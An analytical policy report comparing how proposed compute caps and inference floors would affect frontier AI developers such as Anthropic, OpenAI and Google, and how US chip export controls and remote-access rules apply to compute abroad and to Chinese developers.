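Developer A owns 1,000 units of compute in its home country and uses 400 of them for R&D. Developer B rents 600 units at home and uses 360 for R&D. Developer C owns 100 units at home and 200 abroad, and uses 240 for R&D. All three use the rest of their compute to serve outside customers. The home government considers three rules, and the table shows how much R&D compute each developer would have left under each rule.

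| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 360 | 240 | 1,000 |
| Cloud cap: 300 R&D units per cloud customer | 400 | 300 | 240 | 940 |
| Domestic floor: 70% of compute at home must serve customers | 300 | 180 | 230 | 710 |
| Worldwide cap: 250 R&D units per developer | 250 | 250 | 240 | 740 |

The cap on cloud compute affects only developer B, because B is the only developer that rents it. Developer A is unaffected, even though it does more R&D than B.

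Under the domestic floor, A has to give customers 700 units instead of 600, which leaves 300 for R&D. B has to give them 420 instead of 240, which leaves 180. C has to give them only 70, because only its 100 units at home count toward the floor. It can move its customer work home and use the other 30 home units and all 200 foreign units for R&D, for a total of 230.

The worldwide cap counts R&D wherever the chips are. A loses 150 units and B loses 110. C was using only 240, ten below the cap, so it changes nothing.

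B therefore loses a larger share of its R&D than A or C under the cloud cap (17%) and the domestic floor (half). Under the worldwide cap, A loses the most, 38% compared with 31% for B. C never loses more than about 4%. C does the least R&D when there is no rule, but it overtakes B under the domestic floor.

Which developer is hit hardest varies by rule because each rule's effect depends on something different. The cloud cap's effect depends on whether a developer is a cloud customer. The worldwide cap's effect depends on how much research a developer does, and A does the most. The domestic floor's effect depends on how a developer divides its compute at home. B puts 60% of its compute into research and A puts in 40%, so the floor takes more from B. C puts in the largest share, 80%, but the floor doesn't apply to two-thirds of its chips.

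A regulator who looked only at total R&D would miss most of the difference in how these controls affect A and B. The domestic floor and the worldwide cap reduce the total by similar amounts, 29% and 26%, but A would much prefer the floor and B would much prefer the cap.

### How the real developers compare

Google, Meta and SpaceX resemble A, and OpenAI and Anthropic resemble B. The table below draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and, for Anthropic's spending, on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds models, represents smaller renters.

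| Developer | Who owns the chips | Division between research and customers | Other uses for spare compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Uncertain; R&D perhaps 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Cloud rental, search, advertising |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mostly Meta | Not disclosed | Recommending posts and advertisements |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly SpaceX | Not disclosed; probably more research than customers in 2024 | Rental to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI |
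| OpenAI | Cloud providers | About half and half in 2025 | Its own products |
| Anthropic | Cloud providers | At least 66% research and internal use in the first half of 2026 | Its own products |
| Reflection AI | SpaceX, for at least part | No estimate | Probably few |

#### The cloud arrangement

A rule that works through cloud providers would cover nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute but little of Google's or SpaceX's. Meta has signed several large rental contracts, but Epoch AI estimates that rented chips made up less than a tenth of the compute at Meta's AI laboratory at the end of 2025.

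Heim and colleagues anticipated this gap in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that a developer with its own data centres should not escape the rules by labelling its use as internal or not counting itself as a customer. If the cloud cap in the example also covered a developer's use of its own data centres, A would fall to 300 as well, and total R&D would be 840 instead of 940.

A threshold based on spending would also treat owners and renters of compute differently, because owners can pay less for the same amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest applying frontier regulation to companies whose annual spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount. They think this would stay useful longer than a threshold based on the properties of a single model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute costs less than a dollar an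 hour per H100-equivalent, under half the price of renting Nvidia chips, because Google uses its own custom chips and pays no cloud provider's profit margin. At two dollars an hour, a renter would reach a $1 billion annual threshold with about 57,000 H100-equivalents, while Google could run more than 114,000 before reaching it.

Long contracts add to a renter's exposure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although the money falls due only as they deliver the capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Amazon than the agreed minimum by April 2036, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

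A developer would still have to pay these rental bills under a cap on R&D, so the real cost of using a chip for research is what a customer would have paid for it. In the model of the shadow price, this amount replaces the rental price *p*. A cap would therefore cost a renter much less if customers were waiting for its freed chips than if those chips would sit idle.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is easier for both sides to leave. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes training its own Grok 5 model at a site where Anthropic also rents capacity. SpaceX could keep renting out chips while a cap on R&D was tight, then take them back about three months after the government loosened it. Anthropic would lose the capacity soon after becoming free to use it for research.

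#### Location

When a rule applies only within a country's borders, its effect on a developer depends partly on where the developer's compute is. Nearly all of SpaceXAI's compute is in two data-centre complexes near Memphis, Tennessee, so an American rule covering only domestic sites would still reach almost all of it. The other developers are harder to compare because Epoch AI estimates how much compute each one uses, but not which country it is in.

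In the example, C's foreign chips protect it partly because it can serve customers at home and do research abroad. A real developer might not be able to divide its work completely, because some customers may want their data processed in a particular country, and a chip that is good for inference may be poor for training. How far a government's rules can apply to chips abroad is a separate legal question.

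#### The division between research and customers

An inference floor binds a developer only if its R&D share is above what the floor permits. If *s* is the share of compute that the developer would choose to spend on R&D and *f* is the floor, it can keep 1 − *f*, and the rule cuts its R&D by

1 − (1 − *f*) / *s*.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and running Claude internally, compared with at least 51% a year earlier. If spending roughly reflects how chips are used, a 70% floor, which leaves 30% for R&D, would cut Anthropic's R&D compute by about 55%. It would cut OpenAI's by 40%, based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its compute evenly between R&D and other uses in 2025. The true difference between the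 companies could be smaller, because the two figures come from different periods and some of Anthropic's internal use is probably not R&D.

The way a regulator counts compute can matter about as much as the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for and probably can't redirect to research. Epoch AI thinks these chips could equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own compute. If a regulator counted them as OpenAI's external inference, OpenAI's R&D share would fall from 50% to 40%, and the floor would cut its R&D by only 25%. Anthropic pays for the compute that its cloud partners use in this way, so Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute already includes that use.

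The regulator would also have to decide which parts of a company the floor covers. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used about 1.6 million. Weak evidence suggests that DeepMind used roughly a million of those for R&D. If a 70% floor on the share of compute serving outside customers applied to DeepMind alone, its R&D compute would fall by about half, to 475,000. If the floor applied to all of Google, and search, advertising and cloud rental counted as serving outside customers, Google could keep just over a million for R&D, so the rule would barely bind.

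Anthropic does research on chips that it rents from Google. If Google could count those chips as serving a customer, they would help Google meet its floor even while Anthropic used them for R&D. So a floor would also have to assign each chip to the company that decides what runs on it.

Meta has an advantage similar to Google's. Its AI laboratory used about half of the company's running chips at the end of 2025, and Meta used much of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements. Meta regards that work as central to its business, which earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so it could easily find a profitable use for any chips that a cap took away from the laboratory.

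#### A small renter

Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month, which would rent about 18,000 GPUs at the price per chip that Google pays SpaceX. A cap designed to restrain OpenAI would be so far above this that it would probably never bind Reflection.

A percentage floor would be much harsher. A start-up with no product yet uses all its compute for R&D, so a 70% floor would cut its research compute by 70%, more than it would cut Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The start-up would also need to find customers for a model it hadn't finished training, or leave most of its chips idle. The AI Futures Project's floors are for frontier companies, so most firms of this size would be exempt, but a new company that grew quickly could become subject to them before it had many customers.

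### Does a compute-based slowdown apply to everyone equally?

The AI Futures Project claims that a compute-based slowdown "would apply to all frontier companies equally" and argues that a government could not use a compute rule to punish a company it disliked. The project is comparing compute rules with the risk limits it would eventually prefer.

The domestic floor in the example is a weak counterexample to this. It takes half of B's R&D and almost none of C's, but most of C's advantage comes from its foreign chips, which a government could also count. A fairer test is a 70% floor on all the compute each developer uses worldwide. That would leave A with 300 units of R&D, B with 180 and C with 90, which are cuts of 25%, 50% and 63%. With the same percentage floor for everyone, C goes from the least affected developer to the most affected.

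The cuts become more equal as the floor rises. The AI Futures Project's suggested floors for customers and published safety research would together leave 5% for capabilities work. A's R&D would then fall by 88%, B's by 92% and C's by 94%. Under a complete pause, all three would lose all of their R&D. So the claim is roughly right about the severe slowdown the AI Futures Project has in mind, if "equally" means in proportion to the R&D each company does now.

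The remaining R&D would be less evenly distributed. A would keep 50 units, B 30 and C 15. A started with 1.7 times as much R&D as C and would end with 3.3 times as much, because a percentage floor leaves each developer with R&D in proportion to its total compute. A developer that had concentrated on research would lose a larger share of its R&D than one with a large customer business, even though both followed the same rule.

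Supporters of the claim can reasonably reply that a uniform percentage is hard to aim at a single firm. An official who wanted to hurt B could not raise B's floor without raising A's, and A would object. An auditor can check whether a company used 70% of its compute for customers, whereas it is hard to prove that an assessor exaggerated the risk from a company the government dislikes. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a bribed official would be easier to catch ignoring a breach of a compute rule than making a biased judgement. One could also argue that a slowdown should fall most heavily on the companies that put most of their compute into research.

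This reply is persuasive about how officials would enforce a rule, but less so about how they would write it. In the example, rules that name no developer would still cut different ones. A worldwide cap of 375 units would cut only A, a worldwide inference floor of 50% would cut the other two but not A, and a cap on cloud customers would cut only B.

A government could do something similar with real companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the US, and prospectuses and outside estimates reveal much about how several of them get and use compute. An official could quickly work out which company a proposed number would affect. The definitions leave even more room to target a company, as the two versions of Google's floor show. The AI Futures Project therefore overstates its case when it claims that a government would have "no way" to target a company, though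 it is right that a compute rule leaves less discretion than a risk assessment.

### What resources buy

So far, each developer has obeyed the rule with the chips it already had. A developer with money and some warning can do better. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* reports that at the end of June it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. But Anthropic also has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations falling due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

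#### Finding other work for the chips

An inference floor costs a developer less if customers want the extra inference. The 2026 chip shortage suggests they do, and OpenAI says in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its revenue has tracked its compute for three years.

The increases required are still large. To go from 27% to 70%, Anthropic would have to serve about 2.6 times as much inference from the same chips, while OpenAI would need only 1.4 times as much. If every developer did this at once, prices would probably fall. Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Google and Meta could instead shift compute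 to businesses they already run, if the rule counted that as external inference. Under a plain cap on R&D, they could do so without that condition.

#### Stockpiling before a rule tightens

Although computing time can't be stored, a developer can keep the training data, experimental results and finished models it produces with that time. The AI Futures Project expects companies to generate data early if they see a pause coming. This remains a prediction, because no American cap on R&D has yet given them a reason to do so.

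The size of a developer's other business limits how much it can stockpile. Suppose the government in the example announces the worldwide cap six months in advance. A could move 200 units from customers to research for those six months and gain an extra 100 unit-years of R&D. The cap would leave it with 150 fewer units, so the extra R&D would offset the first eight months of the cap. B has only 240 units serving customers. If it could move 50 of them without losing too much business, it would offset less than three months.

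These figures overstate the benefits of stockpiling, because researchers choose each experiment based on the results of the last and can't usefully run a year's worth in six months. Stockpiled training data stays useful longer, so a developer that relies heavily on synthetic data would gain more from advance notice.

Developers can also stockpile chips. Epoch AI notes that buyers may temporarily purchase more chips than they can install to secure future supply, although this eventually becomes too expensive. A stockpile would help a developer facing a limit on buying or renting compute, but not one facing a cap on how much compute it may use for R&D.

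Extra chips would help more under a percentage floor, because the R&D allowance grows with total compute. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI told investors it is aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030. If it got there, a 5% allowance for capabilities work would be 1.5 gigawatts, not far below the 1.9 gigawatts it had for all purposes at the end of 2025. The same 5% would give a poorer competitor much less compute for that work.

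#### Contracts with several providers

If each provider enforced the cloud cap separately, a developer could get around it by splitting orders between providers, just as it could with a KYC rule. B could rent 300 units from each of two providers, do 180 units of R&D with each, and lose nothing. Even if a regulator added up a developer's use across providers, having several would still protect the developer if the government suspended one or one wanted its chips back.

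Both of the large renters already use several providers. In January 2026 OpenAI described its approach as "partnering rather than owning", with contracts that are flexible across providers and types of hardware (from a post quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*).

Large developers can also add a provider quickly if they pay enough, but few start-ups could afford to. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX in May 2026 covered all of SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second. Deliveries began that month. The full price of $15 billion a year is more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in all of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests it may include a large premium.

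#### Moving from renting to owning

A renter can escape a rule on cloud customers by buying chips. B rents 600 units but would only have to buy 60, because the cloud cap lets it do 300 units of R&D on rented chips and it could do the rest of its research on the chips it bought. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool shared by all its work, so it could presumably shift work around like this fairly easily, at least where the work can run on different types of chip.

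Both of the large renters are moving towards owning their compute, for commercial reasons unrelated to regulation. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes plans to set up its own data centres. OpenAI has working chips of its own design, and its *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes the company's strategy as "Build for breadth, own for leverage". A cloud cap would give both companies another reason to continue.

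The switch is slow, however. CoreWeave cut the time it takes to install hardware after delivery from about three months to weeks, but a developer without a suitable building has to wait much longer. Anthropic generally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A cloud cap would therefore bind B almost completely if it took effect next month, but might not bind it at all if it were announced two years in advance.

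Existing contracts also make the switch expensive, because Anthropic would have to buy new chips while still paying its minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It could avoid most of this double cost if it had enough customers to use the rented chips fully for inference, leaving the new ones for research. A smaller renter is less likely to have enough customers, and may not have the cash to buy chips.

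#### Legal capacity

A developer with good lawyers can influence what counts under a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that anyone measuring training compute has to answer, such as whether the compute used to produce synthetic data counts, and whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They expect companies near a threshold to exploit the answers, and regulators to respond with audits that burden everyone. The same questions would come up under a cap on R&D. OpenAI or Google could afford to argue each of them before the rule was final and again in court, whereas a start-up would probably accept the regulator's reading.

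The wording of a contract may sometimes decide whether a rule applies. Anthropic has agreed to pay Broadcom about $161.2 billion to lease Google-designed chips under five-year equipment leases, about a fifth of the compute commitments that Tom's Hardware adds up from the prospectus. Anthropic will not own the chips, but leasing equipment does not clearly make it a cloud customer either, so a rule that covered only cloud services might not cover these leases.

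## Renting and building capacity abroad

In the example with three developers, C kept almost all of its research under the domestic floor because two-thirds of its chips were abroad. A regulator's power over those chips depends on whose law applies to them. Up to four countries might have jurisdiction: the one whose technology went into the chips, the one where the data centre stands, and the home countries of the company that runs it and the developer that uses it.

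Most of the practical experience with compute controls comes from US efforts since 2022 to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, mainly through laws that apply based on a chip's origin. A pacing rule would restrain a government's own companies instead of foreign rivals, but it would also have to cover compute in other countries.

### How US law follows a chip

US export law covers goods shipped from the US, foreign products that contain more than a small share of American content, and some foreign products made with American technology or equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The rule for this last group, the foreign direct product rule, lets the US regulate chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan even if they never enter America. The law still applies after the first sale, so anyone who resells a chip to another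 country, or changes its user or use within the same country, may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls.

Rental was the weak point in the controls, because a Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could often rent the same chip elsewhere. A customer who uses a chip over the internet doesn't move it anywhere. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not consider cloud computing an export, and that cloud companies had relied on this for nearly twenty years.

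The table shows how the US rules developed and where each one stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Licence needed to sell advanced chips to China | In force, with many amendments |
| Amendments, October 2023 | More chips covered; licensing extended to 43 countries | In force, with later changes |
| KYC rule, proposed January 2024 | Cloud providers would identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Apparently never final |
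| Data-centre authorisation, October 2024 | Easier exports to trusted foreign data centres | Removed in November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licensing, with quotas for many countries | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Rule on sales to China, January 2026 | Some advanced chips allowed under conditions | Licences possible, but Nvidia has stopped selling its H200 there |
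| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could license remote access itself | Passed by the House only |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies a lot of compute | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of newer chips to China and restrict remote access | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |

BIS extended licensing in 2023 because chips were reaching China through other countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone much further, sorting the world into three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes its quota, equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs per country, which a country could double by making certain commitments to the US government. Such a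 quota limits the compute anyone can build in a country, whoever the customers are. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The administration then loosened controls on direct sales to China by allowing exports of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell. In January 2026 it published the conditions in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the US, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and the buyer had to screen for unauthorised remote users. According to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), records released by a House committee chairman show that the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between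 December 2025 and May 2026. The number of chips delivered may be much lower.

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would let BIS control remote access to a chip whose use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Similar provisions may become law sooner through the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach that act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

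The proposed KYC rule seems to have stalled. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2026 to let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill suggests that no general duty to report had come into force.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November BIS issued a rule that closed part of the rental gap. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule was meant to stop companies circumventing the chip controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It works indirectly, because BIS still doesn't license the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre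 provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if the operator of chips already installed abroad starts renting that much compute to Chinese companies, the change of use needs its own licence.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer could therefore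 do serious training at a foreign site without triggering the rule, but a large frontier run would exceed the limit.

To deal with companies splitting their orders, the rule applies its limit to "linked" data centres as a group, meaning sites whose networks let them work as a single unit. That should catch a training run spread over several buildings. It would do less to limit research made up of many separate experiments, which can run on unconnected sites. A developer that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centres would have 7,000 in all, with no site above the limit. This would be awkward to manage, but the gap could matter because experiments take up much of a frontier developer's R&D compute.

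The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or advertisements that users see. A company such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could in principle run its recommendations on foreign chips and free its chips at home for AI research. Developer C did much the same when it moved its customer work home. How much a company could gain depends on whether its chips at home are good enough for training.

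### How a Chinese developer could get compute abroad

A Chinese developer that wants more American-designed chips than it can buy at home could build a site abroad, rent from someone else, use intermediaries to conceal its involvement, or turn to smugglers. Which law matters most depends on the route.

#### Its own site or a subsidiary's

US law requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips will be located, so a Chinese developer can't legally avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applies despite the decision not to enforce that rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

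The country that hosts a data centre controls land, power and permits, and can impose its own requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The developer's home government could also intervene, but China has little reason to help enforce American controls. When it intervened in H200 purchases, it did so for its own purposes, asking companies to hold off ordering while regulators decided how many Chinese chips they would have to buy alongside the H200s, as ServerNews' *Безоблачно* reports.

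#### A lease from a foreign cloud

The best-documented lease is by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Wall Street Journal found in autumn 2025 that INF had gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The chips came in 32 Blackwell systems, in a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought them only after finding INF as a customer. Telepolis also relays reports, without chip numbers, that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

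A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so INF's chips would come to nearly eight times the new limit. A deal like this now needs two licences, one for the end use and another because BIS added Indonesia to its licensing list in November, along with Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Whether such deals were legal before November is disputed. An older rule required a licence for exports "for an entity" based in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says the rule always covered cases where a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's compute remotely, and it advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.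 Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

A provider's nationality matters most for enforcement. An American cloud company has to obey US law in everything it does, but a Malaysian one comes under US export law mainly because of its chips. If the Malaysian company ignores the deadline, the main threat it faces is "future export restrictions". A provider that wants next year's chips will probably take this threat seriously, but it is weaker against one that already has all the chips it needs.

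Rentals in American data centres are a separate gap in the controls. By 2024, ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle for use inside the US, as ServerNews notes. The November rule doesn't appear to affect such rentals because the chips are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over them.

#### A chain of intermediaries

A Chinese developer could rent through a reseller, or pay a foreign firm to train a model for it. The November rule covers indirect access and counts compute used by a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Exporters must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

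This presumption gives suppliers a reason to investigate, but they depend on information from each company in the supply chain. The seller in Taiwan may know the Malaysian data centre well but nothing about the data centre's customer. Local law might force that customer to identify itself, but American export law can only impose consequences on the supplier if the customer does not.

#### Smuggled chips

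Smugglers move the chips themselves into China, usually through a third country. The trade breaks US law, but once the chips are running in a Chinese data centre, American officials can't seize them or switch them off. Officials therefore have to target sellers and middlemen before the chips get there. Representative Michael McCaul alleges, for example, that Nvidia chips sold to a customer called Megaspeed went on to China.

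Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they inferred the total from indirect evidence, including press reports about particular smuggling networks.

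The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At about $43,000 a chip, the price implied by INF's deal, eight transactions of $100 million would buy about 18,000 chips, which gives a rough check on the lower end. The true number could be far higher, because older chips cost less, a network can make many deals, and reporters presumably miss some networks.

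Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in all of 2024 is less than a sixth of the number the US Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies in half a year.

The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers. Congress is also close to requiring some form of location tracking on exported chips.

### American developers' data centres abroad

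American developers are also planning large sites outside the US. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That November xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia.

Export rules affect which chips these developers can send abroad but do little to restrict how they use them. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires a licence for chips going to the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. Chips going to American companies in the five newly listed countries don't need a licence if the exporter files a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. These reports would give a US regulator a partial record of American developers' foreign compute, but they don't limit R&D.

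A pacing rule that didn't count foreign sites could leave a company with far more compute for capabilities work. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 200-megawatt site would run about 180,000 of them. Under the AI Futures Project's suggested floors, a company with OpenAI's capacity would have about 85,000 H100-equivalents left for capabilities work. If the rule ignored a 200-megawatt foreign site, the company could roughly triple that.

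#### A duty on the developer

The simplest way to reach such a site is to regulate the American company that uses it. Congress can regulate what American companies do abroad, but the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that courts should presume a statute applies only within the US unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. A pacing law that capped "a developer's R&D compute" without mentioning foreign sites would invite a lawsuit over whether the cap applied to them.

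A foreign subsidiary raises a further problem, because it is legally a separate company. Congress has dealt with this in its sanctions on Iran, which since 2012 have applied to foreign companies that Americans own or control, with penalties for the parent. A pacing law could do the same, but it would have to define control, since a developer might hold a minority stake in a foreign venture and use most of the venture's compute.

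The wording also matters when a developer rents from a foreign cloud, because a duty on the developer would still apply whoever owned the chips, while a duty only on American cloud providers would not cover the lease.

We expect a developer to obey American law when it conflicts with a foreign partner's wishes, because the developer's managers, investors and most of its chips are in the US. Home law is therefore a much stronger constraint here than in the Chinese case, where the home government doesn't want to enforce the control. Amodei's proposal would rely on the same law, since an agency that can forbid a company to train a model doesn't need to know where the company planned to train it.

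#### Export law as a substitute

A president who couldn't get a pacing law through Congress might try to use export controls. BIS could issue a rule like the one on remote access, requiring a licence to use American chips abroad for more than a certain amount of R&D. Because a change of use can count as a transfer, the rule might also cover chips already in foreign data centres.

The AI Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent. It would have required American cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US. BIS was thus prepared to count a company's compute worldwide, but it never enforced the rule, so no court had to decide whether it could.

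Developers would have a good case against a pacing rule based on export law. Congress gave BIS its authority over exports to protect national security and foreign policy, and the agency would have to explain why an American company's research in Abu Dhabi threatened either when the same research in Texas needed no licence. The rule would also do little to slow development by itself. Export law doesn't apply to chips used at home, so a developer could move its research back to the US.

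A developer doing frontier research abroad needs its models there as well as its chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, but BIS rescinded that restriction, along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, in the November rule.

#### A duty on anyone who sells

Other governments can regulate an American developer through their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a model in the EU, wherever they trained it, so a developer can't avoid the Act by moving a training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi. Such rules bind a developer only if it wants to sell the model in the market they cover. They are poorly suited to pacing AI development, because a developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months without offering it to anyone.

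### How quickly offshore capacity can grow

A developer that already has chips abroad can respond to a domestic rule almost immediately, as developer C did. Renting more takes longer, especially in a market as tight as 2026's.

A new data center needs power, a building and chips, and whichever takes longest to get determines when it can open. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 122 days, but it put them in an empty factory it already had and used portable gas turbines for power. The Abu Dhabi site is probably a better guide to building from scratch. Its first 200 megawatts were due between seven and nineteen months after the announcement. OpenAI's R&D used roughly 950 megawatts at the end of 2025, half of the company's total, so replacing all of it abroad would take nearly all of the one-gigawatt Abu Dhabi site.

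Foreign sites compete for the same chips as American ones, so a developer can't escape a shortage by building in another country. The US can make the wait longer by delaying or refusing licences, and BIS reviews applications under the November rule case by case, with no published quota. Licensing constrains American developers less in the five newly listed countries, where they don't need a licence, and it doesn't affect chips that have already arrived.

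## What chip export controls did to the developers they targeted

The US controls on chip sales to China are probably the best available test of whether controls on access to compute can bind developers. Chinese developers pay more than their foreign rivals for the same chips, face delays, and use inferior hardware, although a worldwide chip shortage and Beijing's own import limits explain some of this.

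### What restricted chips cost in China

The easiest product to follow is a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. Nvidia can't legally sell it in China, but smugglers do, so we can compare the Chinese price with the price elsewhere. The figures for late 2025 and April 2026 come from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Those for October come from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* in Tom's Hardware, which relays reporting by the Financial Times.

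| Date | Price in China | Price abroad | Chinese premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | $550,000 | 82% |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 367% |

The worldwide shortage may explain why the price rose by a fifth abroad, but in China it rose nearly fivefold.

The ban on selling Nvidia's B300 chips to China seems to have added little to what Chinese buyers paid per server while smuggled machines were easy to get, and a great deal once they weren't. The ban was in place throughout, so the change came mainly from enforcement. In March 2026 US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds Nvidia servers, and the supply of smuggled machines dried up. Nvidia also cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half.

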